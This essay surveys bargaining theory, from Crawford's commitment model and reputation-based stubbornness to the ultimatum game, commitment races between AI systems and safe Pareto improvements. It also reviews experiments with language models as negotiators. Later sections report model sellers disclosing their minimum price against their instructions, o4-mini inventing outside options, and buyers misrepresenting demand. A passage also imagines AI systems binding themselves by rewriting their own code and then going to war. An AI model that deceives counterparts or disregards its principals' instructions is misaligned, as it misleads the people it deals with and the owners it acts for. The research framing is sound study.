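Vincent Crawford modeled this danger formally in 1982. Dutta (2012), in *Essays on the Impact of Commitment on Bargaining and Efficiency*, describes the model's two stages. In the first, both sides announce demands at the same time. If the demands add up to more than there is to share, each side privately learns in the second stage how much it would lose by backing down, then either sticks to its demand or accepts the other's offer. If both stick, they get nothing.

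A simplified example shows why sensible people would take such a risk. A and B are dividing $100, and each can try to commit to a demand of $70. Each attempt has a 30 percent chance of success. If only one side is committed, the other accepts $30. If neither is, they split the money evenly, and if both are, they get nothing.

| | B tries | B does not try |
|---|---|---|
| **A tries** | A $45.50, B $45.50 | A $56, B $44 |
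| **A does not try** | A $44, B $56 | A $50, B $50 |

A is better off trying to commit whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both try and reach an impasse 9 percent of the time. Each expects $45.50, but would get $50 if neither tried. If attempts succeeded half the time, A would do better not to try when B does, expecting $40 instead of $37.50. Both sides are thus sure to attempt a commitment only when attempts usually fail. This fits a result that *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta, 2011) attributes to Crawford, that every equilibrium carries some risk of disagreement when a high cost of backing down is unlikely.

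People sometimes fail to agree even when they know what there is to divide. *Behavioural Economics*, a set of lecture slides by Crawford (2013), reviews three experiments by Alvin Roth and collaborators from around 1980. Pairs of participants exchanged messages and proposals by computer to divide 100 lottery tickets. Each participant's share of the tickets was his chance of winning his own prize, typically $5 for one and $20 for the other. Depending on what the participants knew, between 8 and 33 percent of the pairs failed to agree by the deadline and got nothing. Failures were most common when both knew enough to appeal to more than one idea of a fair split, such as equal tickets or equal expected winnings, or when it was not public who knew what. Some participants also hid information to their advantage. When only the $20 players knew both prizes, they usually kept theirs secret, and most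 of their partners settled for half the tickets, though many suspected this was unfair.

If both sides know in advance the penalty for backing down, commitment need not end so badly. Dutta analyzed a version of Crawford's game in which the penalty grows with the amount conceded. Suppose A and B each lose a dollar's worth of face for every dollar they concede. A demands $80 of the $100 and B responds with $45, so they are $25 apart. If B backed down, he would get $20 but lose $25 worth of face, so he prefers no deal. A would get $55 and lose $25 worth of face, so she gives in. B's stubbornness is credible because A's high demand left him so little to gain by conceding. Had she asked for $60, B would have had to demand over $80 before he preferred no deal to backing down, and A would then have preferred no deal too.

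In equilibrium, each side in this example gets between a third and two-thirds of the money, and a side with a higher cost of backing down does better. Dutta (2023) extended the game to repeated rounds in *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*. The parties agree immediately if they can drop any plan that both would rather replace. Without that assumption, there are also equilibria in which they open with extreme demands and gradually soften them, which delays agreement.

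Commitments can also be designed so that nobody can use them to extort a concession. In *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) trained simple learning agents (not language models) that propose their own next actions and then decide whether to commit. The proposals bind only if every agent commits, whereas Schelling's buyer can bind himself without anyone's consent. In the prisoner's dilemma, where each player normally gains by betraying the other, this rule makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium.

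### A contest of stubbornness

A bargainer who cannot bind herself can still pretend that she will never yield. The bluff can work if the other side thinks there is even a small chance that it is true. Abreu and Gul (2000) modeled what happens when both sides can bluff this way in *Bargaining and Reputation*.

Each party is either rational or stubborn. A stubborn party always demands the same share, accepts that share or more, and refuses anything less. A rational party can imitate a stubborn one for as long as it likes. Suppose A and B each demand $60 of the $100, each is stubborn with probability 5 percent, and money loses value at a rate of 10 percent per period.

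If A lowered her demand to $55, B would know that she is rational, because a stubborn party would never do this. She would still have to worry that he is stubborn. Abreu and Gul show that if the parties can make offers quickly, she would then give in to his full demand almost immediately. The reasoning is the same as in the Coase conjecture, with the stubborn party in place of the $140 buyer. Lowering her demand at all is therefore as bad for A as accepting $40, so her only sensible options are to keep demanding $60 or accept $40. B is in the same position. They are in a *war of attrition*, a contest in which each side loses by waiting but hopes that the other will quit first.

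If A waits a short time *dt*, she loses interest on the $40 she could have had, which is 0.1 × 40 × *dt*. In return she may gain $20, if B gives in during that time. Write λ for the rate at which B concedes. If waiting were clearly worthwhile, A would never concede, and if it were clearly a waste, she would concede at once. In equilibrium the cost and the benefit of waiting must be equal:

0.1 × 40 = λ × 20, so λ = 0.2 per period

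B faces the same calculation, so A also concedes at a rate of 0.2. If both demand a share *a* of the total and the interest rate is *r*, each concedes at a rate of *r*(1 − *a*)/(2*a* − 1).

Each side concedes at a random moment, and on average somebody gives in after about two and a half periods. Since a rational A is indifferent between conceding now and conceding later, she can expect no more than the $40 she would get by conceding now. The same is true of B, so together they expect $80 and lose the other $20 to delay. Larger demands waste more. If both demanded $80, each would expect $20 and they would lose $60. The losses are slightly larger if one party really is stubborn, because it holds out even when conceding would earn it more.

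Only rational parties concede, so each period without a concession makes it more likely that the other party is stubborn. B's estimate that A is stubborn rises from 5 percent to 14 percent after five periods and 37 percent after ten. After about 15 periods, each is certain that the other is stubborn, and concessions stop. Both must become certain at the same moment. If B became certain first, a rational B would concede immediately, and A, expecting this, would have stopped conceding shortly before. The talks fail permanently only if both parties are stubborn, which has a probability of 0.25 percent. Almost all of the damage occurs in talks that eventually end in a deal.

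### When it pays to seem stubborn

If one side is in a stronger position, the other often gives in at the start. Levin's lecture notes *Bargaining and Reputation* (2006) give a short derivation, and the figures below come from his formulas. The dollar amounts are what a rational party expects at the outset.

| Change from the symmetric case | Who may yield at once | Probability | A expects | B expects |
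|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nobody | – | $40 | $40 |
| B's interest rate is 5 percent | A | 78% | $40 | $56 |
| B is stubborn with probability 20 percent | A | 75% | $40 | $55 |
| A demands $70 | A | 53% | $40 | $46 |
| A demands $50 | B | 45% | $45 | $50 |

If B is more patient, so that waiting reduces his payoff half as much as before, A needs to concede at a rate of only 0.1 to keep him indifferent. Her silence is then weaker evidence of stubbornness, and on its own would take 30 periods to convince him, compared with 15 for his silence to convince her. For both to reach certainty together, A has to concede at the start with a probability of 78 percent. If she doesn't, B's estimate that she is stubborn jumps from 5 to 22 percent, and the war of attrition begins from there. The effect is much the same when B is instead more likely to be stubborn, because he starts with a stronger reputation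 for stubbornness.

Pretending to be stubborn helps a bargainer most when only one side can do it. If B is certain to be rational and A has even a small chance of being stubborn, A gets what a stubborn party would demand, without delay, when offers follow each other quickly. Pretending also helps a party that is more patient or starts with a stronger reputation. When two bargainers in equal positions both make greedy demands, pretending destroys part of the surplus, and each gets no more than they would have by giving in immediately.

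The last row of the table shows a self-interested reason for moderation. If A asks for $50 instead of $60, her expected payoff rises from $40 to $45, assuming B still thinks there is a 5 percent chance that she is stubborn. B gives up less by conceding, so he is more likely to yield at the start. Asking for $70 gets A nothing extra and helps B.

Abreu and Gul let the parties choose among many possible stubborn demands. As the probability of real stubbornness goes to zero, the delay disappears and the shares depend only on patience. If A's interest rate is 10 percent and B's is 5 percent, A gets a third and B gets two-thirds, the same as in Rubinstein's game with quick offers. As long as both sides can make offers frequently, the result doesn't depend on who may make them or exactly how often, unlike in Rubinstein's game.

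The outcome depends on what the stubborn parties are like. Abreu and Gul acknowledge that it could change if a stubborn party would secretly accept, say, 80 percent of its demand, because an offer between the two demands could then succeed. They also mention a related model by Compte and Jehiel in which delay persists no matter how unlikely stubbornness becomes.

A party that negotiates with several others has more at stake in each concession. *Reputational Spillovers* (2026) extends the model to a central party, C, that bargains separately with A and B while each can see what happens in the other negotiation. A stubborn party never concedes, so if C yields to A, B learns that C is rational. C then has no reputation for stubbornness left in its negotiation with B, and in Abreu and Gul's model a party in that position gives in at once. A company that uses one program to negotiate with thousands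 of suppliers could face the same problem if the suppliers tell each other about their deals. Schelling pointed out that the usual excuse in this position, "If I did it for you I'd have to do it for everyone else", works only if the others will find out. A negotiator who wants a concession from such a company may do better by offering to keep it secret.

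## The ultimatum game: refusing a small share

The ultimatum game reduces a negotiation to one offer and one answer. An experimenter provides a sum, say $100, and one player, the *proposer*, offers part of it to the other, the *responder*. If the responder accepts, they split the money as proposed. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. They play only once, so a responder who dislikes the offer can't wait for a better one.

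The textbook prediction in economics is that a responder who cares only about money will accept $1, because the alternative is nothing. A proposer who expects this should offer $1 and keep $99. The ultimatum game is the one-round version of the turn-taking games discussed earlier.

Real bargains can come close to an ultimatum game. In *Ultimatum Game*, Yudkowsky imagines a town with one used car for sale and one person who wants it. The car is worth $5,000 to the seller and $8,000 to the buyer. If the buyer refuses to pay more than $5,300, the seller can take a tenth of the $3,000 surplus or none of it.

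### What people do

Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze introduced the game in 1982. Responders have often refused offers they saw as unfair, according to the research reviewed in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (Niszczota and Antoniou, 2026). Yudkowsky reports one set of acceptance rates for a $10 pot, and approximate rates for people who did well on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. The table adds the proposer's expected earnings from each offer.

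| Offer | Accepted by all participants | Proposer expects | Accepted by high scorers | Proposer expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 96% | $4.80 | 99% | $4.95 |
| $4 | 79% | $4.74 | 92% | $5.52 |
| $3 | 45% | $3.15 | 51% | $3.57 |
| $2 | 27% | $2.16 | 33% | $2.64 |
| $1 | 20% | $1.80 | 26% | $2.34 |

A selfish proposer who knew these rates would offer $5 to the average participant and $4 to a high scorer. The textbook offer of $1 is the worst choice in the table. Most proposers seem to understand this, since 85 percent offer at least $4. But they have motives besides fear of refusal, since people rarely keep everything in the *dictator game*, where the other player can't refuse.

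Responders are harder to explain, because each refusal costs them money. The economists Fehr and Schmidt suggested that people dislike being worse off than others. In their model, a responder who gets less than the proposer values the offer at its dollar amount minus a penalty, which is the gap between the two shares times a personal weight, α. Someone who accepts $30 of $100 ends up $40 behind, so accepting is worth 30 − 40α. Refusing is worth zero, so anybody with an α above 0.75 refuses. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the same formula to calculate a language model's α from the lowest offer it usually accepts.

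But a dislike of unequal outcomes can't be the whole explanation. Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003), whose experiment Yudkowsky cites, found that responders were far more willing to accept $2 of $10 when the rules prevented the proposer from offering more. The split was just as unequal, but the proposer wasn't to blame for it. *Social preferences or moral concerns* (2025) notes that some people who behave selfishly in the dictator game also refuse positive offers as responders, and that people are more likely to refuse an offer if they would have made a higher one themselves. It proposes that responders partly ask themselves what would happen if everybody acted as they do.

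Attitudes also vary between societies and may depend on who makes the offer. CORE Econ's *Unit 4 Strategic interactions and social dilemmas* describes an experiment in which almost half of a group of Kenyan farmers refused an offer of 30 percent. In two experiments by Niszczota and Antoniou, 2,658 people in Britain and the United States judged it more acceptable to refuse an offer from a language model acting for somebody than the same offer from a person. They also cite an experiment in which responders demanded more when a language model made the offer. A program that bargains with people may therefore have to offer them more than a human proposer would.

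### When refusing pays

A responder who doesn't care about fairness can still gain from a reputation for refusing low offers. If the proposer is sure that the responder will turn down anything under $40, the proposer's best offer is $40. Under the textbook argument, this threat to refuse is empty.

Repetition can make the threat to refuse credible. If refusing $30 today would raise every later offer from $30 to $50, the responder would be ahead after two more offers. Refusing is then in the responder's ordinary self-interest, but only if the same proposer returns or others hear about the refusal.

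The threat can also work in a single game if the proposer can predict the responder. People can predict each other only roughly, but if the responder is a program, the proposer might be able to read its code or test thousands of offers on a copy of it. The responder's rule then affects the offer, and a rule of refusing low offers earns more than a rule of accepting them. Yudkowsky bases his analysis on *logical decision theory*, which evaluates a choice as the output of a procedure that others may be able to predict. The more standard *causal decision theory* evaluates a choice only by its effects, so it recommends taking the $1.

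A responder could also use predictability to demand $90. A proposer who took this demand as fixed would offer $90 and keep $10. But giving in gives responders a reason to make such demands, so a proposer can adopt a rule too. Yudkowsky suggests offering $90 at most 55 percent of the time and a low amount otherwise. Because the responder refuses the low offers, it expects at most $49.50, slightly less than the $50 it would get by settling for an even split.

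He makes an exception for obstacles that nobody designed. A farmer shouldn't abandon a field because it yields less than a "fair" amount of grain, since abandoning it won't make it yield more. Refusal makes sense only against a party whose offer depends on how it expects the other party to react.

### A graded rule

A responder who thinks $50 is fair could refuse any lower offer. That would deter greedy proposers, but it would also prevent a deal with someone who honestly thought $49 was fair. Yudkowsky's alternative is to accept low offers with a probability just small enough that the proposer gains nothing by making them.

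Suppose the proposer offers $30 and would keep $70. If the responder accepts with probability 5/7, the proposer expects 5/7 × $70 = $50, the same as from an even split. So the responder should accept with a probability slightly below 5/7. Yudkowsky gives a formula that does this for any offer *q* below the fair amount. For a $100 pot, it is

probability of accepting = (50 / (100 − *q*))^1.01

The exponent of 1.01 makes the proposer's expected gain fall slightly as the offer gets lower.

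| Offer | Probability of acceptance | Proposer expects | Responder expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 100% | $50.00 | $50.00 |
| $40 | 83% | $49.91 | $33.27 |
| $30 | 71% | $49.83 | $21.36 |
| $20 | 62% | $49.77 | $12.44 |
| $10 | 55% | $49.71 | $5.52 |

The responder does badly when the offer is low, but a self-interested proposer who knows the rule has no reason to make a low offer. If the proposer offers $45 and sincerely believes it is fair, the responder still accepts 91 percent of the time. *Probabilistic Negotiation*, which adapts the rule to a pot of 10, quotes Yudkowsky's reason for this leniency, which is that a low offer might be an honest mistake.

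Under this rule, a proposer loses only slightly by making a low offer, and Yudkowsky shows that a few more lenient responders can make such an offer profitable. If most responders accept $30 70 percent of the time, the proposer gets $49 on average. Others, whom he calls doves, accept it 90 percent of the time, which gives the proposer an average of $63. If more than one responder in 14 is a dove and the proposer can't tell them apart, offering $30 is more profitable than offering $50. The people in the earlier table were much harsher, accepting $3 of $10 only 45 percent of the time. If the other responders behaved like them, doves would have to make up well over half of the population before a 30 percent offer paid better than an even split.

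The rule also depends on the proposer being able to predict the responder. If the proposer can't do this, refusing 29 percent of $30 offers costs the responder about $8.60 per offer and gains them nothing. Yudkowsky argues that people may behave as if others could predict them because proposers do have a fair idea of how responders react. But in an anonymous game, the proposer's fear of refusal comes from how responders behave in general, so a selfish responder could accept every offer and still benefit from other people's refusals.

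Even with a known responder, the proposer has to believe the exact probabilities. A single refusal of $30 fits both the graded rule and a rule of always refusing. A proposer would need the responder's code, or a long record of its answers, to tell the two rules apart. The responder must also stick to its rule, even though it would always earn more by accepting once it has seen the offer.

### Disagreeing about what is fair

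The graded rule assumes that the fair amount is already known. An even split is an obvious choice when two strangers divide $100, but bargainers who differ in their needs or attitudes to risk may have several reasonable standards of fairness to choose from.

In the earlier example, A's utility is the square root of the dollars A gets, and Nash's solution gives A about $33 of the $100 instead of $50. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, another well-known standard, each side gets the same fraction of the best result it could hope for, which gives A about $38. If B offers $33 because B believes Nash was right, but A considers $50 fair, the graded rule makes A refuse about a quarter of the time, even though neither is greedy or confused about the facts.

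Stastny and colleagues discussed this problem in 2021 as *normative disagreement*. Greater intelligence wouldn't necessarily resolve it, because A and B can both do the mathematics correctly and still prefer different standards. Each also has an incentive to favor the standard that gives it more. Yudkowsky's rule weakens this incentive, since an agent doesn't benefit from claiming a larger fair share than others recognize. But he acknowledges that nobody has formally derived the rule, or the fair amount it needs, from a decision theory.

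### Racing to commit

Parties who disagree may each try to settle the matter by committing to a position first. This can go wrong if each commits before learning of the other's commitment, as when Schelling's bargainers have both already mailed their letters. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argues that advanced AI systems could have an especially strong incentive to commit first.

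His argument concerns agents that choose entirely by expected consequences. Once such an agent learns that its opponent is bound to a demand, it gives in if giving in is better than conflict. Knowing this, it has reason to bind itself before it learns of the opponent's commitment. In the game of Chicken, where two drivers head toward each other and the one who swerves loses, the first to throw out the steering wheel wins, but if both do it at once, they crash.

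An agent may work out what another is committed to before they meet, and it then has to take that commitment into account, so the chronological order of events is not quite what matters. Agents are therefore under pressure to commit before thinking much about their opponents, but an agent that commits early knows less about which demands are reasonable.

Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each decide to punish anyone who bullies them. One thinks that demanding more than the Nash solution is bullying, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution as its standard. Years later they meet and go to war. In the $100 example, the two standards are only about $5 apart.

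Kokotajlo argues that an intelligent agent would weigh the danger of disaster, but that the advantage of committing first would still push it to act sooner than would be best for everybody. Even if people seldom carry out ruinous threats, he points out that a program could bind itself far more thoroughly than a person can, by changing its own code, and could more easily convince others that it had done so.

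He says he holds his claims weakly, and the race isn't inevitable. An agent that expects its opponent to be bound has good reason not to commit to an incompatible demand. In the simplified version of Crawford's game, for instance, when commitment attempts succeeded half the time, an agent no longer benefited from trying to commit against an opponent who was also trying. An agent that expects others to follow the graded rule would also gain nothing from binding itself to an excessive demand.

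However, its opponent may have committed before learning about the rule, perhaps because it expected a softer policy. In *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni (2026) makes this objection to policies meant to give threats no reward. In his example, two AI systems each build a successor bound to demand 60 percent of a resource. If each can check the other's successor only after a delay, both may find out too late that their demands add up to 120 percent.

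### Making failure cheaper

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022) proposed the *safe Pareto improvement*, a way around such disputes that doesn't require the parties to agree on what is fair. It is a change in how the parties bargain that leaves neither worse off, however they would have bargained without it. The idea grew out of unpublished work that Oesterheld did at the Center on Long-Term Risk in 2016, according to the center's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*.

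Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) give an example in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, using a version of Chicken. Both players can dare or swerve. Player 2 can also concede, which gives Player 1 a payoff of 8 and Player 2 nothing. Player 2 always does better by swerving, so conceding is normally useless. But conceding produces the highest combined payoff, which the players could share through a side payment.

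Before the game, the players agree to write "dare" or "swerve" on paper as a symbol instead of taking that action. They bind themselves to then take the real actions and make the payments that the agreement assigns to the pair of words they wrote.

| Player 1 / Player 2 | Ordinary payoffs | Payoffs under the agreement | What they actually do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dare / Dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | Both dare with probability 5/12; otherwise both swerve |
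| Dare / Swerve | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | Player 2 concedes, Player 1 pays 3 |
| Swerve / Dare | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | Player 2 concedes, Player 1 pays 5 |
| Swerve / Swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | Player 2 concedes, Player 1 pays 4 |

Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5. This rescaling doesn't change which choices are better, or by how much in relative terms, so a player who would have dared in the ordinary game has the same reasons to write "dare". Both players can therefore expect the same pattern of play. Neither is worse off in any of the four cases, so both can sign even if each is convinced that the other would have swerved.

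The method works only if the players can bind themselves jointly before they play. The payments in this example also require something the players can transfer. The players must never choose an action that is always worse for them than another, and they must play the rescaled game as they would have played the original. It must also be possible to help one player without hurting the other, which rules out games where one player's gain always equals the other's loss. In an earlier paper, *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025), Sauerberg and Oesterheld showed that even determining whether such an improvement exists can be computationally hard.

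*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) describes a related method called renegotiation. Each party submits a program that makes its usual demand. If the demands clash and both programs allow renegotiation, the programs switch to an outcome better for both parties. DiGiovanni notes that under suitable conditions each party can end up at least as well off as if it had fully conceded to the other's demand. If A and B each demand $60 of $100, both would then get at least $40 instead of nothing.

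That protection may encourage bigger demands. If A is sure of $40 whenever B demands $60, A risks nothing by raising its own demand from $60 to $90, which cuts B's guarantee to $10. B may then refuse to take part. DiGiovanni treats this as an open problem and says parties will join only if joining doesn't lead the other side to demand more. He also warns that an AI system could commit itself in a way that rules out such agreements before anyone has considered them. He wrote in April 2026 that he and his colleagues had found current models mostly poor at reasoning about the subject.

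### How language models play

Researchers have mostly given language models the plain ultimatum game, which has none of these mechanisms. In *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents*, Guan, He and colleagues (2025) gave models personal profiles based on answers to the World Values Survey and had them play as proposers and responders. In a single round, proposers offered an average of 41.0 out of 100, within the 40 to 50 percent range usual for average offers in human experiments. Responders refused low offers much more often than high ones.

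They then ran 300 pairs of agents through ten rounds. The average offer fell from 40.0 in the first round to 26.9 in the tenth. Refusals rose in the middle rounds, peaking at 19.0 percent in the seventh, then fell to about 2 percent by the end.

The responders refused some offers, but not enough to stop the decline. Even if they had refused an offer of 30 at the peak rate of 19 percent, the proposer would still have expected about 57, more than from an even split. By the last round, a proposer who offered the average amount kept about 73 and was almost never refused. Under the graded rule, responders would have refused such an offer about a third of the time.

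Accepting a small share late in the game could be sensible, because a refusal in the last round can't raise later offers. But the responders may have got used to small shares, and the averages don't distinguish these explanations. Either way, the proposers ended up taking much more for themselves without making a better argument or finding a better outside option.

A few words about an agent's character can change the smallest offer it will accept. *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (Fan, Murugan and colleagues, 2026) tested 40 agents running on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, a model from late 2024. The smallest offer the agents accepted was slightly more than 30 out of 100, and it fell to 10 when the researchers told them to be altruistic. In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, that is a drop in α from about 0.75 to 0.125. The researchers also gave the model worked examples before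 the game. Varying how many of these ended in acceptance moved the threshold between roughly 10 and 40.

Fan and colleagues count accepting a low offer as altruism. But a purely selfish responder would also accept 10 out of 100, so we can't tell from the choice alone whether an agent is being kind or just taking the money. The agent's owner gets the same amount either way. A proposer who knows the agent will accept as little as 10 can offer that and keep 90, so making an agent more agreeable can cost its owner money.

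In *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025) assigned greedy, fair or selfless characters to six models in 2,700 games over $10. The models included OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini, a version of DeepSeek-R1 and two of Meta's Llama models, all much weaker than the best models of late 2026. Two fair agents always reached a deal. Greedy proposers reached a deal in 95 percent of games with selfless responders and 93.7 percent of games with greedy responders.

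These figures aren't directly comparable with the human ones, because a responder who refused could get another offer, for up to five rounds. The agents nearly always chose strategies that suited their assigned characters, but greedy and selfless agents proposed or accepted less extreme shares than the researchers expected. Yadav and colleagues suspect that training models to be agreeable to users also moderates how they play such roles.

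Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, induced emotions in Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, both by describing a feeling in the prompt and by altering the model's internal activity. Sadness and disgust made it refuse more unfair offers, as they do in people. Prompts could have extreme effects in other tasks. When told to act afraid, the model almost never gambled, even when the odds were good.

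Telling a model to maximize its own payoff makes it less likely to refuse low offers. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, summarize earlier studies in which models refused low offers unless they were told to act as purely rational maximizers. How closely the models resembled people depended on the model and the wording. A company that tells its agent only to "maximize profit" may therefore get one that accepts any share, however small, which is a poor policy if the other side can find out.

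### Does reasoning make models less generous?

Many newer models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Tak and colleagues found that this made several families of models more consistent in their choices and more likely to pick the option with the highest expected value. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3-4B's choices between a gamble and a sure amount almost exactly matched those that maximize expected value.

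Reasoning models won't necessarily be stingier. A responder that maximizes its immediate payoff accepts more low offers, but a proposer with the same goal offers what the responder is likely to accept. A well-informed proposer of this kind would offer $4 or $5 of $10 to the people in the earlier table, and slightly over 30 out of 100 to Fan and colleagues' ordinary agents.

The experimental evidence is limited. In the games of Yadav and colleagues, the two reasoning models, o3-mini and the DeepSeek-R1 version, tied for the highest acceptance rate with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which are not reasoning models. The DeepSeek model settled in the fewest rounds. These results don't suggest that reasoning models are more inclined to refuse, though the models differ in many other ways, which makes the comparison less informative. Qwen3-4B was not consistently self-interested even with reasoning turned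 on. It named lower prices for selling an object than for buying the same one, which would lose money in a real market. Tak and colleagues suggest that training to be helpful may lead models to quote fair prices instead of pursuing their own interests.

### Bargaining or remembering

The ultimatum game is one of the most famous experiments in economics, so language models' training data almost certainly includes descriptions of it. A model's offer of 41 out of 100 may therefore reflect an estimate of the risk of refusal, or it may just repeat what people typically offer.

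Fan and colleagues examined Llama 3.3 70B's internal activity during the game using a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks down this activity into features that people can interpret. The most active features included ones for payoffs in social situations, game theory, and the language of offers and counteroffers. A less active one concerned descriptions of experimental procedures and participants' tasks in research studies. The model therefore seems to have represented the bargaining problem, but it probably also recognized that it was in something like an experiment. However, an active feature doesn't prove that the model based its decision on it.

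Guan and colleagues had models play survey respondents of a certain age, country and income, so the models were predicting what such people would do. An average offer of 41 shows that the prediction is realistic, not that a model would offer 41 on a client's behalf. The change in offers over ten rounds is harder to explain as recall of a single number. But Guan and colleagues say that the change resembles the pattern in repeated experiments with people, and a model could have learned that pattern from its training data too.

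A model responding in these tests also has no use for the money. A person who refuses $30 gives up real money, but a model gives up only a number in a prompt, unless its instructions or training give that number some importance. To find out whether a model is bargaining or repeating a textbook result, researchers could vary details that should change only a bargainer's offers. For example, they could pair the model with responders who reliably accept 15, or with responders who refuse anything below 60. A strong optimizer that learned this would offer 15 to the first group and 60 to the second, while a model repeating the textbook result would keep offering about 40 to both.

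## Haggling: language models compared with people and with equilibrium play

Haggling over several rounds lets a proposer concede or hold out, which is impossible in the ultimatum game because it allows only one offer. Researchers can also choose unfamiliar goods and prices, which makes it harder for a model to repeat a textbook result. They can compare the model's offers with those of people in the same position or with the equilibrium.

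### A house for $225,000 to $235,000

Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, used a house-sale negotiation that another team had already run with people. The asking price was $240,000, and both sides read a description of the house and the prices of three similar ones nearby. The seller would take no less than $225,000 and the buyer would pay no more than $235,000, but neither knew the other's limit. The researchers ran 100 self-play negotiations for each of four small OpenAI models, and tried both free conversation and offers that contained only a price.

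| | Median price, conversation | Seller's share at that price | Median price, offers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | $230,000 | 50% | $230,000 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | $228,500 | 35% | $228,000 |
| o4-mini | $226,300 | 13% | $226,000 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | $225,000 | 0% | $225,000 |
| GPT-4o-mini | $225,000 | 0% | $225,000 |

The sellers run by GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini gained nothing in at least half of their sales. Some sellers told the buyer their minimum price early, although their instructions forbade it.

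But the same model also played the buyer, and $225,000, the seller's exact minimum, is the best possible price for a buyer. Opening at that figure is excellent if the seller accepts it, though Shah and colleagues criticize the models' buyers for doing so because they think it shows a failure to work out how much room there was. The models may not have worked out the figure themselves, because the buyer's target price is $225,000 in the prompts that the researchers published for a later part of the study.

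### The shape of a concession

Price is only the end result. To compare how negotiators get there, researchers fit curves to their offers. Faratin, Sierra and Jennings published a widely used formula in 1998:

price at time *t* = *r* + (1 − *t*^(1/β)) × (*s* − *r*)

Here *s* is the starting price, *r* the reservation price and *t* the fraction of the available time that has passed. The number β determines when the concessions come. Suppose the bicycle seller starts at $190 and will go down to $100. If β is 1, her price falls steadily and is $145 at the halfway point. If β is 0.5, she is still asking $167.50 by then and makes most of her concessions near the deadline. Negotiation researchers call this a Boulware strategy, after a General Electric executive known for take-it-or-leave-it offers. If β is 2, she concedes early and is already down to $126. (Shah and colleagues print the labels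 for early and late conceders the wrong way round.)

This formula can't describe somebody who holds firm, gives way and then holds firm again. Shah and colleagues therefore used the hyperbolic tangent, a function that rises from −1 to 1 in an S shape:

offer at turn *x* = *d* + *b* × tanh(*ax* − *c*)

The offers move from one side of *d* to the other. The total movement is twice *b*, *a* determines how abruptly it happens, and *c* determines when. The researchers fitted separate curves for buyers and sellers and calculated a "concession-rigidity index" from each:

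index = 1 − 1.32 / (|*a*| × *T*)

*T* is the number of turns, and 1.32/|*a*| is the number of turns between the curve's two sharpest bends. The offers move fastest between these bends, where a little under 60 percent of their total movement happens. In a six-turn negotiation, that part of the movement takes a little over one turn when *a* is 1, which gives an index of 0.78. When *a* is 0.25, it takes more than five turns, and the index is 0.12.

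"Rigidity" is a misleading name for this index, which measures timing and is a poor guide to who bargained harder. The formula doesn't contain *b*, so a seller who gives up $10,000 in one jump scores the same as one who gives up $1,000 in one jump. GPT-4o-mini's sellers scored 0.74 in conversation, slightly above the human sellers' 0.72, but typically ended at their minimum. GPT-4.1-mini's buyers had the lowest score, 0.008, and typically paid the lowest possible price. The index is also imprecise, because talks averaged only five or six turns, leaving very few offers from which to estimate four parameters.

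### Strong and weak positions

The clearest weakness appeared when the researchers changed the story but kept the limits the same. In one version, the seller had plenty of interested buyers and no need to hurry. In another, the seller wanted to get rid of the house during a recession. The buyers were either casual investors or parents living in a small apartment with no other house under consideration. A strong optimizer would bargain harder with someone in a hurry.

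A stronger bargaining position mostly didn't get the models a better price. GPT-4o-mini's median price was $225,000 in all six scenarios when it had the description of the house, and GPT-4.1-nano's was between $233,800 and $235,000. With o4-mini, the desperate seller got $235,000, more than the $226,300 that the seller in a strong position got.

For some models, the description affected the price more than who was in the stronger position. GPT-4.1-mini settled at $225,000 in every scenario without the description, but its median price was between $230,000 and $233,800 with it. Two of the three comparable houses had sold for more than $233,000, so the model may have based its price on those sales.

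The models also bluffed. By the researchers' count, o4-mini invented an outside option 7 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for people.

### A supply contract with a calculated solution

In the house sale, people were the standard of comparison, but a strong optimizer wouldn't necessarily aim for an even split. Liang and Xu chose a problem with a known equilibrium. A seller makes goods for $30 each, and a buyer resells them for $60. They negotiate the order size and the total payment, taking turns for up to ten rounds. The buyer knows whether it can expect to sell about 80 units or about 40, while the seller knows only that the two are equally likely.

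The best order is 80 units if demand is high, which creates a surplus of roughly $2,160, and 40 units if demand is low, which creates roughly $960. A buyer with high demand has reason to pretend demand is low, because the seller would then expect a smaller payment.

In equilibrium, a buyer who makes the first offer reveals its demand through the size of its order, and the seller accepts. A seller who goes first proposes a contract that suits only a buyer with high demand. A buyer with low demand refuses and makes an acceptable counteroffer in the second round. Equilibrium play takes 1.25 rounds on average across the conditions that Liang and Xu tested.

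They ran 2,160 self-play negotiations with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, and the rest of their 9,840 negotiations varied the pairings and the instructions. In self-play, the models almost always agreed and realized 95.4 percent of the possible surplus, but they took an average of 2.98 rounds. Sellers who went first proposed 60.5 units on average, about halfway between the best order sizes for the two possible buyers. An order of 60 wastes about $370 of surplus with either buyer, so the agents had to haggle to reach a better one.

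Some buyers with high demand pretended that it was low. An AI classifier found this strategy in about 14 percent of high-demand buyers' turns, compared with 1 percent for buyers whose demand was low. But high-demand buyers used it least when they were impatient, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts.

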